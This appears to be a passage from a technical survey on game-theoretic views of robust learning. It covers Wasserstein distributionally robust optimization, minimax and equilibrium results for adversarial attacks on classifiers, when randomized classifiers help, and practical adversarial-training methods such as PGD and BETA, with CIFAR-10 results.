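In distributionally robust optimization, a statistician picks a decision θ, such as the coefficients of a forecasting formula, on the basis of a sample. The sample gives a reference distribution P̂, but the true distribution may differ from it. The statistician therefore plans for every distribution in a ball around P̂. The ball contains each P that one can make by moving probability within P̂ at a total cost of at most ε, where moving one unit of probability from ẑ to z costs c(z, ẑ). When the cost is a power of a distance, this is a ball in the *Wasserstein distance*. The problem is

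$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \sup_{P\in B_\varepsilon(\hat P)}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim P}\bigl[\ell(\theta,z)\bigr].$$

The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes the inner problem as that of a fictitious adversary, "nature", who acts after the decision-maker has committed. The ball does not change with θ, so this is worst-case planning over a fixed attack set. Nature does not need to randomize further because it already chooses a probability distribution. The expected loss is linear in P and the ball is convex, so nature's side of the problem satisfies the convexity and concavity conditions in Sion's theorem.

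Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues (2023), in *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give conditions for the rest. The set Θ must be convex, and the loss must be convex in θ for every data point. In addition, mild continuity and finiteness conditions apply, and each player needs a reason not to run off to infinity:

- For the statistician, there must be a distribution in the ball under which the decisions with an expected loss below any given level form a compact set. A best decision then exists.
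- For nature, the cost of moving probability must grow with distance faster than the loss does. A worst distribution then exists.

Under both conditions, the statistician's best decision and nature's worst distribution form a Nash equilibrium. Having the same value for both orders of moves does not guarantee this. For example, suppose the data are a single observation at 0, the loss is θ² + √(1 + z²) − 1, and ε = 1. If ε limits the average distance moved, nature can move a probability of 1/n to the point n. The loss at θ = 0 is then 0.90 for n = 10 and 0.99 for n = 100, and it approaches 1 but never reaches it. Both orders of moves have the value 1, but there is no equilibrium because nature has no best choice. If ε instead limits the average squared distance, nature does best by moving all the probability to the point 1 (or −1), for a loss of 0.41.

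When an equilibrium exists, the robust decision is also the ordinary optimal decision for one particular distribution, which statisticians call the *least favorable* one. Blanchet, Murthy and Si (2019), in *Confidence Regions in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation*, use this to relate the robust estimate to a confidence region. They show that if the ball shrinks at the right rate as the sample grows, the set of parameter values that are optimal under some distribution in the ball is asymptotically a confidence region for the true parameter. By the minimax result, the robust estimate lies inside this region or a slight enlargement of it. *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (2021) also interprets the robust estimate as the optimizer's Nash strategy against nature. Blanchet and colleagues' theorem requires squared-distance costs, smooth non-negative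 losses and a reference distribution made of data points, but Shafiee and colleagues drop all three requirements.

In some problems, the form of the equilibrium is known. *Bridging Bayesian and Minimax Mean Square Error Estimation* (2019) studies how to estimate an unknown quantity from noisy observations when the reference distribution is normal. Restricting the statistician to affine formulas (a linear formula plus a constant) can only raise the value, and restricting nature to normal distributions can only lower it. The two restricted problems have the same value, so neither restriction changes it.

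Shafiee and colleagues also compute equilibria. For a finite data set, and a loss that is the largest of finitely many functions convex in θ and concave in z, both players' problems reduce to finite convex programs under some further convexity conditions. Nature has a harder problem when it moves first, because it must do well against every decision at once. As a result, in their image-classification experiment, pictures drawn from nature's Nash strategy can fool a person as well as an algorithm, while those from its best response to the robust classifier fool only an algorithm. The convexity condition excludes deep neural networks, so the theory doesn't guarantee an equilibrium for them.

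Results from 2025 and 2026 make the same distinction between planning first and interchanging the order. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proves, under a shared assumption on the loss, that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists if the parameter set is compact. It requires convexity in the parameters only for the minimax equality. *On the Global Optimality of Linear Policies* (2025) studies control of a system with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, where nature picks the noise distribution from a ball around a Gaussian. The ball is defined by the Sinkhorn distance, a transport cost with an added entropy term. The relevant set of covariance matrices is convex and compact, so Sion's theorem yields a Nash equilibrium in which the controller's rule is linear and nature's distribution is Gaussian.

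*Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (2026) applies the idea to games with several players whose interests need not conflict. Each player judges its strategy by the lowest expected payoff over a set of distributions. The paper adds an adversary for each player, who picks a distribution from the set and gains what that player loses. A player's payoff is linear in its own strategy and in its adversary's distribution, so Sion's theorem applies to each pair separately. A combination of strategies is an equilibrium of the original worst-case game exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game together with some choice of distributions by the adversaries.

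## Deterministic and randomized classifiers under attack

Deep neural networks do not meet the convexity conditions of the minimax results for distributionally robust problems, so those results do not establish whether an attacker who moves first against an image classifier can do as much damage as one who moves second. That depends on the number of labels and on whether the defender can randomize.

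### Adversarial training as a game

After the defender commits to a classifier θ, the attacker can move each input u, with correct label c, to any point u′ in a set B(u). This set is usually the ball of all points within a distance ε of u. Euclidean distance gives a round ball, and a limit on the change to each pixel gives a box.

An attack on all the data is a rule r that picks a point r(u, c) from each ball. Since the choice for one input does not restrict the choice for any other,

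$$\max_r\ \mathbb E\bigl[\ell(\theta,r(u,c),c)\bigr]\ =\ \mathbb E\Bigl[\max_{u'\in B(u)}\ell(\theta,u',c)\Bigr].$$

A single attacker who always picks the most harmful point in each input's ball does the most possible damage at every input, and so also maximizes the defender's average loss. Adversarial training, which minimizes the average of these worst-case losses, is therefore a zero-sum Stackelberg problem with a fixed attack set. A classifier that solves it exactly is both worst-case optimal and an optimal Stackelberg strategy for the defender, however complicated the network.

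The equation can fail if the attacker has a single budget shared across all inputs. For example, an attacker who can alter only one picture in ten may do much less damage than the value on the right side.

With infinitely many inputs, the error rate under attack may not be well defined for every classifier, as Pydi and Jog (2022) point out in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, avoid this problem by letting the attacker change the whole data distribution, as long as it moves no probability further than ε and changes no labels. This attacker can randomize by sending half the copies of a picture one way and half another. Against a known classifier, it does exactly as much damage as an attacker that sends each input to a single point. As in the guard's game, randomizing helps the attacker only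 if it moves first.

### Three labels

Suppose three equally likely inputs have labels 1, 2 and 3 and lie at the corners of a triangle whose sides are 1.9 long. The attacker can move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to 1. The midpoint of a side is 0.95 from two corners, so the attacker can move either of those inputs there. The centre is about 1.1 from every corner, so the attacker cannot move all three inputs to the same point.

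A deterministic classifier gives each midpoint only one label, so the attacker can use the midpoint between inputs 1 and 2 to fool it on at least one of them. The same is true of the other pairs, so at most one of the three inputs is safe. The best deterministic classifier therefore errs on 2/3 of inputs under attack. A classifier that always answers 1 achieves this.

A randomized classifier can answer 1 or 2 with equal probability at any point the attacker can reach from both input 1 and input 2, and do the same for the other pairs. Under the strongest attack, each input then gets the right answer with probability 1/2, so the error rate is 1/2. No classifier does better. To prove this, let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities of a right answer on the three inputs under the strongest attack. At the midpoint between inputs 1 and 2, the probabilities of answering 1 and 2 add up to at most 1,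 so q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1. The same holds for the other two pairs, and adding the three inequalities gives q₁ + q₂ + q₃ ≤ 3/2, so the average probability of a right answer is at most 1/2.

If the attacker moves first, it can move each input to either of its two midpoints with equal probability. Each midpoint then receives its two labels equally often, so the defender is right only half the time, even if it knows the attack. The table gives the error rates under the same assumptions as the guard's table.

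| Who can randomize | Error rate if the defender moves first | Error rate if the attacker moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Only the defender | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Only the attacker | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An attacker who moves first without randomizing can bring only two of the three inputs together, so the defender misclassifies only one.

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) solves the example for unequal probabilities. If no label has a probability above 1/2, the best randomized classifier is right half the time. Otherwise, the best classifier always gives the most likely label. The paper presents its formula, the largest of p₁, p₂, p₃ and 1/2, as the loss, but it is the share of right answers. In a smaller triangle, where the attacker can move all three inputs to the centre,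 randomizing does no better than always giving the most likely label.

This example cannot arise when the attacker's limit applies to each pixel separately, because three boxes with parallel sides always share a point if every two of them overlap. But with five labels, randomization can still help. Suppose the inputs are at (0, 0), (2, 0), (3, 2), (1, 3) and (−1, 2), and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 1. The inputs then form a ring, and the attacker can make two of them identical only if they are neighbours. Since two neighbours cannot both be safe, the best deterministic classifier protects two of the five and errs on 3/5, while the best randomized one errs on 1/2. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) finds the same two error rates for a ring of five inputs with round balls.

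### Why two labels need no randomization

With two labels, 0 and 1, a randomized classifier is a function h, where h(x) is the probability of answering 1 at x. The defender can produce the same probabilities by drawing a number t uniformly between 0 and 1 and answering 1 wherever h(x) is above t. Each value of t gives a deterministic classifier.

To fool this classifier, the attacker does best to move an input with label 1 to the point in its ball where h is smallest, and an input with label 0 to the point where h is largest. These moves are best for every t, so knowing t would not help the attacker. The randomized classifier's error rate under attack is therefore the average, over t, of the deterministic classifiers' error rates under attack, so at least one deterministic classifier does at least as well as the randomized one.

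The argument fails with three labels because the attacker's best move depends on which classifier is drawn. In the triangle, some of the classifiers misclassify input 1 at one midpoint, and others do so at the second.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, prove the two-label result with threshold classifiers of this kind, and the result requires that the defender can use them. If the defender can use only linear classifiers, randomizing can help even with two labels. In one of their examples, every linear classifier has an error rate of at least 1/3 under attack, but an equal mixture of two has an error rate of 1/4.

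Meunier and colleagues' opening example also restricts the defender. Half of the inputs are at 0 with label −1, and a quarter each are at −1 and 1 with label +1. The attacker can move an input by up to 1. One classifier answers +1 only below −1/2, and another only above 1/2. Under attack, each is always wrong, while an equal mixture of the two is wrong 3/4 of the time. But a classifier that always answers −1 is wrong only half the time, and no classifier can do better, because the attacker can move every input to 0. Mixing the first two classifiers therefore helps only if the defender is limited to those two.

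### Which equilibria exist

For two labels, Pydi and Jog prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomizes. The defender can choose any measurable classifier, and its loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The inputs must lie in ordinary d-dimensional space or another space where any two points have a midpoint, because the attacker needs to move two inputs that are 2ε apart to the same point. The value of the game is the minimum error rate on the attacked data, maximized over attacks. The 2023 paper by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describes the equilibrium as approximate, and credits Awasthi and co-authors with proving that an exactly optimal deterministic classifier exists under mild assumptions.

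Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Randomization matters*, also for two labels. In their game, no equilibrium without randomization exists, and for every deterministic classifier some mixture does better. Their attacker, however, incurs a penalty λ, between 0 and 1, for each input it moves (or, in another version, a penalty proportional to the distance). It therefore moves only inputs close enough to the classifier's boundary to change the answer. This clears one label's inputs from a strip along the boundary, so the defender's best reply is to give the strip the other label, and the attack is then no longer optimal. Without the penalty, the attacker loses nothing by moving every input toward the boundary. Pinot and colleagues show that an equilibrium can then exist, as it does for two bell-shaped distributions.

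Randomizing helps because an attacker who does not know which classifier the defender will draw incurs the cost even when the attack fails. Suppose λ = 0.2 and an attack on an input would fool half of the classifiers in the mixture. An attacker who doesn't see the draw gains 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average. An attacker who sees it attacks only when that will succeed, and gains 0.8 half the time, or 0.4 on average. Pinot and colleagues keep the game zero-sum by subtracting the attacker's cost from the defender's loss; it would not be zero-sum if the defender counted only errors.

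Meunier and colleagues prove a minimax theorem for any number of labels and any set of classifiers, including neural networks of a fixed design. The attacker pays no cost. They assume that:

- the loss is never negative and never exceeds some fixed bound;
- for each classifier, the loss is upper semicontinuous in the input.

Under the two listed conditions, if the defender can randomize over the classifiers, the game has the same value whichever player moves first. The loss need not be convex in θ, because the set of attacked distributions is convex and compact and the expected loss is linear in the defender's probabilities. The attacker always has an optimal strategy. The defender has one if the set of parameters is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in θ. For neural networks with continuous activation functions, the 0-1 loss satisfies the two listed conditions if a tie counts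 as an error. But it may not be lower semicontinuous in θ, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at a tie. In that case the theorem guarantees only approximate equilibria, which can be arbitrarily close to exact. With finitely many classifiers, an exact equilibrium exists.

Engineers usually train with a *surrogate loss*, a smoother substitute for counting errors. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, extend Pydi and Jog's results to a very general class of surrogate losses and remove some of their technical restrictions. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) uses this theorem to return to error rates. Take the surrogate that is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer with a confidence above some margin ρ, and falls in a straight line between them. Let f\* be the best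 classifier for this surrogate, P\* the attacker's best choice of attacked distribution when it moves first, and R the average loss on attacked data. Then

$$\inf_f R_\rho(f,P^*)=\inf_f R_{0/1}(f,P^*)\le\max_P R_{0/1}(f^*,P)\le\max_P R_\rho(f^*,P).$$

The equality holds because, on data with a known distribution, the smallest possible surrogate loss equals the smallest possible error rate. The last inequality holds because the surrogate loss is never less than the error count. By the minimax theorem, the first and last terms of the chain are equal, so all the terms are equal. The classifier f\* therefore also has the lowest possible error rate under attack.

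Frank and Niles-Weed say that their results explain transfer attacks, which are designed for one classifier but also fool others. An attacker who moves first needs an attack that works against every classifier, and by the minimax theorem such an attack can do as much damage as one chosen in reply to the best classifier. Pinot and colleagues conclude that an attack designed to work on every classifier is always weaker than one designed for a particular classifier, but this conclusion depends on their attack cost.

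### Any number of labels

The inequalities for the triangle extend to any finite data set. Let p_v be the probability of input v and q_v the chance of a right answer on it under attack. Dai and colleagues show that the best randomized classifier solves a linear program:

$$\text{maximize }\sum_v p_vq_v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{v\in e}q_v\le 1\ \text{ for all } e,\quad q\ge 0.$$

Here e stands for any group of inputs with different labels that the attacker can move to a common point. As in von Stengel's proof, the dual program describes the other player, in this case the attacker, and its variables specify how often to bring each group together. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, rewrite the problem as an optimal transport problem with one distribution for each label. Solving it and its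 dual gives the optimal robust classifier and the optimal attack.

For a deterministic classifier, each q_v must be 0 or 1. The 2025 paper by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues measures what randomizing gains by comparing the best whole-number solution with the best fractional one. Draw a line between any two inputs that the attacker can bring together. They prove that randomizing can help only if at least one of these structures is present:

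- a *hole*, which is a ring of more than three inputs with no lines across it, such as the ring of five;
- an *anti-hole*, which is a hole with lines and missing lines exchanged;
- a group in which the attacker can bring together every pair but not the whole group, such as the triangle.

None of these structures guarantees a gain. For example, the triangle gives none if one label has a probability above 1/2.

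Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also show that the gain can approach 1/2. For example, n equally likely inputs with different labels can all lie exactly 2ε apart in n − 1 dimensions. The ε-balls around any two inputs then touch at one point, and no three share a point. A deterministic classifier can protect only one input, while a randomized classifier can be right half the time on each. With ten labels, the deterministic classifier's error rate is 0.9 and the randomized classifier's is 0.5.

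The gain from randomizing is less certain on real images. On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues reported 55% accuracy under attack for a mixture of two classifiers, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training. Meunier and colleagues gained just over one percentage point, and training two models took about four times as long as standard adversarial training. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that later work found methods for building such mixtures more vulnerable than originally claimed.

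*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) studies people who change their data to get a better decision. It gives conditions under which the best randomized classifier has a lower loss than the best deterministic one, and finds that training a randomized classifier reliably takes about as much data as training a deterministic one. It also warns that existing regulations may limit the use of randomized decisions in some areas.

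### An attacker who sees the draw

All these gains assume that the attacker knows the defender's probabilities μ but not which classifier the defender draws. The attacker then needs one change that works well on average over the draws. If it sees the draw, it can choose a different change for each classifier. The two losses are

$$\mathbb E_{(u,c)}\max_{u'\in B(u)}\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\ell(\theta,u',c)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb E_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathbb E_{(u,c)}\max_{u'\in B(u)}\ell(\theta,u',c).$$

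If the attacker can see which classifier was drawn, randomizing gains the defender nothing. The loss is then the average loss under attack of the classifiers in the mixture, which cannot be lower than that of the best one. In the triangle, the order of moves matters again, with an error rate of 2/3 if the defender moves first and 1/2 if the attacker does.

How the defender randomizes also matters if the attacker can see the result. In the triangle, the defender can reach an error rate of 1/2 by tossing a separate coin for each pair of labels. If the attacker sees the tosses, no input is safe in two of the eight possible outcomes, and the average error rate is 3/4, which is worse than that of the best deterministic classifier. The defender can instead rank the three labels at random and give the higher-ranked label wherever two inputs can meet. The error rate is still 1/2 if the ranking stays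 hidden, and it rises only to 2/3 if the attacker sees it, because the input with the top-ranked label is always safe.

An attacker with several attempts can also defeat randomization without seeing which classifier was drawn. If the defender draws a new classifier for each attempt and the attacker needs only one success, an input in the triangle is classified correctly on both of two attempts with probability 1/4, so the error rate is 3/4. The 2023 paper by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues mentions this kind of attacker but studies average accuracy on a single attempt.

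A defender who wants to avoid these risks can remove the randomness. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes doing this by fixing a set of random draws in advance and taking a majority vote. The vote is a deterministic classifier, so it must err on at least 2/3 of inputs in the triangle and cannot always match the randomized classifier's error rate. Randomized smoothing is a related method that classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) names it and adversarial training as the two broad approaches to robustness. The noise averages out small regions of wrong answers near an input, but for nonlinear classifiers, enough noise to remove those regions also introduces many new errors.

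## What adversarial training solves in practice

Adversarial training gives the Stackelberg plan only if its optimization problem is solved exactly, and no known method does that for deep networks. Engineers replace the error rate with a loss that is easier to minimize, and they stop the search for the most harmful attack after a few steps. They also train the classifier on attacks computed against an earlier version of it. Each shortcut can produce a classifier that does worse under attack than the exact solution would.

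### Maximizing the loss without causing an error

A network gives each label j a score f_j and answers with the highest-scoring label. Its training relies on gradients, which describe how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter. The error on a picture is 0 or 1 and hardly ever responds to a small change, so engineers minimize a surrogate instead, usually the *cross-entropy*

$$\ell=-\log_2 p_c,\qquad p_c=\frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}},$$

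where p_c is the probability that the network gives to the right label c. When the network answers wrongly, some other label is more probable, so p_c is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least 1. The cross-entropy is therefore never below the error, and a defender who pushes it down also pushes down an upper limit on the error rate.

The same property works against the attacker. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that raising an upper bound on the error need not cause an error. In one of their examples, the input has two coordinates, u₁ and u₂, and the scores of the three labels are −u₂, −u₁ and u₁. The input is (0, −1), its correct label is the first, and the attacker can move it by up to 0.8. The attacker maximizes the cross-entropy by moving it to (0, −0.2), where the loss is 1.40. The scores there are 0.2, 0 and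 0, so the answer is still right. A diagonal move to about (0.57, −0.43) gives a lower loss, 1.33, but a wrong answer, because the third label's score is 0.57 and the first label's is 0.43.

Maximizing the cross-entropy raises the total probability of the wrong labels, but an error requires only one of them to become more probable than the right label. With two labels there is only one wrong label, so maximizing the cross-entropy also causes an error whenever the attack set allows one.

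### Different objectives for the attacker and the defender

Robey and colleagues let the attacker maximize the *margin* by which the best wrong label beats the right one:

$$\delta_m\in\arg\max_{\delta\in S}\ \max_{j\ne c}\ \bigl[f_j(u+\delta)-f_c(u+\delta)\bigr].$$

A positive margin means an error, so if any permitted change causes an error, δ_m does. The defender then minimizes the cross-entropy at δ_m. Write err(δ) for the error after the change δ. Then

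$$\max_{\delta}\mathrm{err}(\delta)=\mathrm{err}(\delta_m)\ \le\ \ell(\delta_m)\ \le\ \max_{\delta}\ell(\delta).$$

Robey and colleagues claim that the usual surrogate removes all guarantees of robustness. The chain shows that this is too strong if the attacker finds the exact maximum: the right-hand term, which standard adversarial training minimizes, is still an upper limit on the worst-case error. Their own objective is a tighter limit. The game is "non-zero-sum" only because the two players use different substitutes for the error rate. Underneath, the attacker still wants the errors that the defender wants to avoid. (An attacker with another goal altogether is a separate problem.)

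The BETA algorithm runs one attack for each wrong label. Each attack takes gradient steps to increase that label's margin, and moves the perturbation back into the permitted set whenever a step takes it outside. BETA keeps the perturbation with the largest margin, and the trainer then updates the model with one step to reduce the cross-entropy at that perturbation. With ten labels, BETA runs nine attacks per picture instead of one.

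Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images with ten labels, and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8/255 of its range. They compared BETA with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps to increase the cross-entropy, and with FGSM, which takes a single step. They tested each network with five attacks, both at its best checkpoint (the saved copy most accurate on held-out images) and at the end of training. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks.

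| Attack used in training | Accuracy without attack, end of training (%) | Lowest accuracy under attack, best checkpoint (%) | Lowest accuracy under attack, end of training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 1 step | 75.43 | 40.30 | 0.00 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.21 | 43.64 | 39.45 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.30 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 81.72 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

An engineer who keeps the best checkpoint gains little from BETA. BETA's advantage is larger at the end of training because of *robust overfitting* in the PGD network, whose accuracy under attack on new pictures peaks soon after the engineer first reduces the step size and then falls. Robey and colleagues attribute this to the surrogate. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) attributes it to the network memorizing features that an attacker can reverse. The BETA experiment does not settle which explanation is right, because BETA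 also uses about nine times as many attack steps on each picture as PGD, and a more thorough attack might help by itself.

BETA also works well for testing classifiers trained by others. On nine of the strongest CIFAR-10 classifiers, its accuracy estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, and it took about a fifth of the time. But another attack that targets one label at a time matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine with the same number of steps, so attacking the labels separately may matter more than the exact objective.

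### When the search for an attack stops too early

A trainer whose simulated attacker stops early underestimates the worst case. It also tends to pick defences whose worst case it underestimates especially badly, because they look good. Suppose the guard's planning software only simulates attacks on B. It estimates the loss as 6x and recommends x = 0, with an expected loss of zero. The real attacker goes to A and the defender loses 10, the most it can lose with any defence.

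Something similar happened to the FGSM network in the table. At the end of training, it classified 94% of pictures correctly under the FGSM attack, more than without any attack, but it classified none correctly under the strongest attack. The trainer had produced a network on which one-step attacks fail, so it looked robust when tested with FGSM.

Later one-step methods delay the collapse to larger attack budgets. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports accuracy under AutoAttack on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. At a budget of 8/255, the one-step method N-FGSM reached 22.7%, close to the 23.8% of ten-step PGD. At 32/255, N-FGSM fell to zero, while PGD reached 4.1% and a method designed to prevent the collapse reached 3.5%.

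Any test of a finished classifier has the same weakness, because it also searches for the worst attack and may miss it. Measured accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on accuracy under the worst attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) gives the usual precautions of using several kinds of attack, adapting them to the defence and checking that they have converged. AutoAttack uses fixed settings and checks convergence automatically.

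The accuracies in the table are modest because the networks are small. A much larger 2023 network by Wang and co-authors reaches 70.69% under AutoAttack in Robey and colleagues' comparison. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a still larger one, by Bartoldson and co-authors, as first on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The robust CIFAR-10 classifiers covered in *VanillaBench* (2026) get 82–94% of ordinary pictures right, and 27–64% under AutoAttack. In its direct comparisons between robust and ordinary classifiers of the same design, the robust ones were 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate on ordinary pictures.

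### When training goes round in circles

Suppose the guard and the attacker take turns, and each makes its best reply to the other's last move. The guard stands at A, the attacker hits B, the guard moves to B, the attacker hits A, and so on. The guard loses 6 and 10 alternately, or 8 on average, whereas a guard who commits to x = 5/8 loses only 3.75 on average.

Small steps do not cure this if both players take them. The guard's expected loss can be written as

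$$L(x,q)=3.75-16\,(x-\tfrac58)(q-\tfrac38).$$

If both players follow their gradients at the same time with a step size of 0.01, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 2.56% at every step. If they alternate, they circle the equilibrium without approaching it. The average of x over many rounds approaches 5/8, and a guard can use that average because guards can randomize. But averaging a network's parameters produces another network, which is not guaranteed to be robust.

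*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that alternating best replies can fail to converge even for a linear classifier with two labels, c = 1 and c = −1. The classifier gives each feature i a weight w_i. Feature i has average value cμ_i, and the attacker can shift it by up to ε. The paper calls the feature *non-robust* if ε is at least |μ_i|, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse the feature's connection with the label.

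When μ = 0.01, ε = 0.02 and the weight is positive, the attacker shifts the average from 0.01c to −0.01c, and the trainer responds with a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the average the other way, to 0.03c, and the trainer goes back to a positive weight. If there are enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the weights never settle.

The game has a Nash equilibrium, in which the classifier is unique and ignores every non-robust feature. The attacker shifts each of these features by its average, 0.01 in the example, so that it carries no information on average. Since the classifier gives these features zero weight, the attacker gains nothing by choosing a different shift. The attacker's equilibrium strategy in the guard's game, q = 3/8, works the same way.

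Balcan and colleagues also train the classifier as a Stackelberg leader. They insert the formula for the attacker's best reply into the loss and minimize

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\max\bigl(0,\ 1-c\,w^\top u+\varepsilon\textstyle\sum_i|w_i|\bigr)\Bigr]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

The term with ε increases the trainer's loss for every weight that the attacker could exploit. One test used artificial data with one robust feature, which matched the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 non-robust ones. The alternating method classified every unaltered input correctly but none under attack, while the leader's method was right 70% of the time with or without an attack. On handwritten zeros and ones, the leader's method reached about 80% accuracy under attack after ten rounds, compared with about 20% for the alternating method.

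These experiments took five gradient steps against each attack. With a single step, the two methods did about equally well, which surprised Balcan and colleagues. This happens because the gradient of ε|w_i| is ε times the sign of w_i, which is also what the current worst-case attack adds to the gradient, so both methods take the same first step. They diverge only when the trainer keeps taking steps against an outdated attack. With two steps the alternating method lost about 10 points of accuracy, and with three almost 20. Trainers of deep networks commonly take one step per attack, as Robey and colleagues do, so they are less prone to this failure than the theorem suggests.

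### Local minimax points

For deep networks, neither a Nash equilibrium nor a Stackelberg equilibrium is easy to find, so researchers ask what a local search can reach. In a *local Nash equilibrium*, neither player gains from a small move while the other stays put. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* argues that this is the wrong standard when the attacker moves second, and proposes the *local minimax point*. The attack y\* must be a local maximum of the loss against x\*, and for every small enough radius r, the defence x\* must be a local minimum of

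$$g_r(x)=\max_{|y-y^*|\le r}L(x,y).$$

*Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) interprets this as robust optimization on an infinitesimal scale, where the defender plans for the worst attack in a tiny set around y\*.

For example, let L(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y². At (0, 0), a defender who expects the attack to stay at 0 would move, because the loss would then be −x², which is negative for every other x. But the attacker would respond to x with y = 5x/2, raising the loss to 5.25x². So (0, 0) is a local minimax point but not a local Nash equilibrium.

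Gradient steps by both players can also converge to a point where the attacker could increase the loss by moving. Let L(x, y) = 2x² + 4xy + y², where the defender chooses x and the attacker chooses y. With equal small steps, the players converge to (0, 0), even though the loss at x = 0 is y², so any move by the attacker increases it. If the attacker's steps are more than twice as large as the defender's, they no longer converge there. In general, as the ratio of the attacker's step size to the defender's grows without limit, the attacker behaves almost like a player who moves second, and the stable points become the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases.

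However, the best defence overall may not be a local minimax point. The worst-case plan often balances two attacks, as the guard's does. At x = 5/8 the loss has slope −10 against an attack on A and slope 6 against an attack on B. Since neither slope is zero, a search that follows only one of the attacks would move away. If the attacker instead makes its best reply after each of the guard's small steps of size η, x rises by 10η when it is below 5/8 and falls by 6η when it is above, so it stays close to 5/8.

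The same paper proves that if the loss is smooth and each simulated attack comes within ε of the maximum loss, then over T steps of this method the expected squared slope of a smoothed version of W falls in proportion to 1/√T, down to a floor proportional to ε. A small slope does not imply that W is near its minimum. The guarantee is also weak when ε is large, as it was for the network that learned to defeat one-step attacks.

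### Differentiating through the attacker's reply

If δ(θ) is the attack on classifier θ, the gradient that takes the attacker's reply into account is

$$\frac{d\ell}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\theta}+\Bigl(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\Bigr)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\delta}.$$

Ordinary adversarial training uses only the first term. If δ(θ) is the unique maximizer of ℓ over a fixed attack set, the second term is zero by Danskin's theorem, because the small shift in the maximizer as θ changes does not affect the loss to first order. The second term matters when the search stops early or when the attacker maximizes a different function from the one the defender minimizes. Both happen in practice. In Robey and colleagues' two-objective formulation, the attacker and defender optimize different functions, but the training loop still treats each perturbation as a constant.

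Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026), in *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, describe two established ways to compute the second term. Implicit differentiation derives it from the second derivatives of the attacker's objective, and unrolled differentiation works backwards through the steps of the attack. Both require the trainer to know how the attack works. Their own method changes one parameter at a time, runs the attack again and measures how the perturbation moves. A full pass therefore needs millions of attacks, one more than the network has parameters. The convergence proof assumes that the attacker always has a unique best reply that changes smoothly. This is false even in the guard example, where the attacker switches from A to B at x = 5/8. If the attacks remain inexact, the result has an error that grows with the number of parameters.

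On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 10/255, Qiu and colleagues' method reached 39.1% accuracy under attack and 77.2% without. FAST-BAT, an earlier method that uses a linear approximation of the attacker's objective, reached 39.8% and 76.0%, and FAST-AT, a one-step method without a response term, reached 32.6% and 73.3%. Qiu and colleagues compared their method only with fast training methods, so it remains open whether the response term would improve on ten-step PGD.

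## When the attacker has goals of its own

In the classification games, the attacker wanted the errors that the defender wanted to avoid. Other attackers also have costs and aims that matter little to the defender, so the defender has to decide whether to plan for an opponent that pursues its own interest or one that tries to harm the defender. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, trace this difficulty to the 1920s, when Borel and von Neumann had each player choose the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff. That choice makes sense in a zero-sum game, because an opponent that pursues its own interest is also trying to harm the player.

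### The order of the three losses

Let S\* be the defender's loss when it commits to the best mixed strategy under strong tie-breaking, and let (x^N, q^N) be any Nash equilibrium. In every finite two-player game,

$$S^*\ \le\ L(x^N,q^N)\ \le\ W^*.$$

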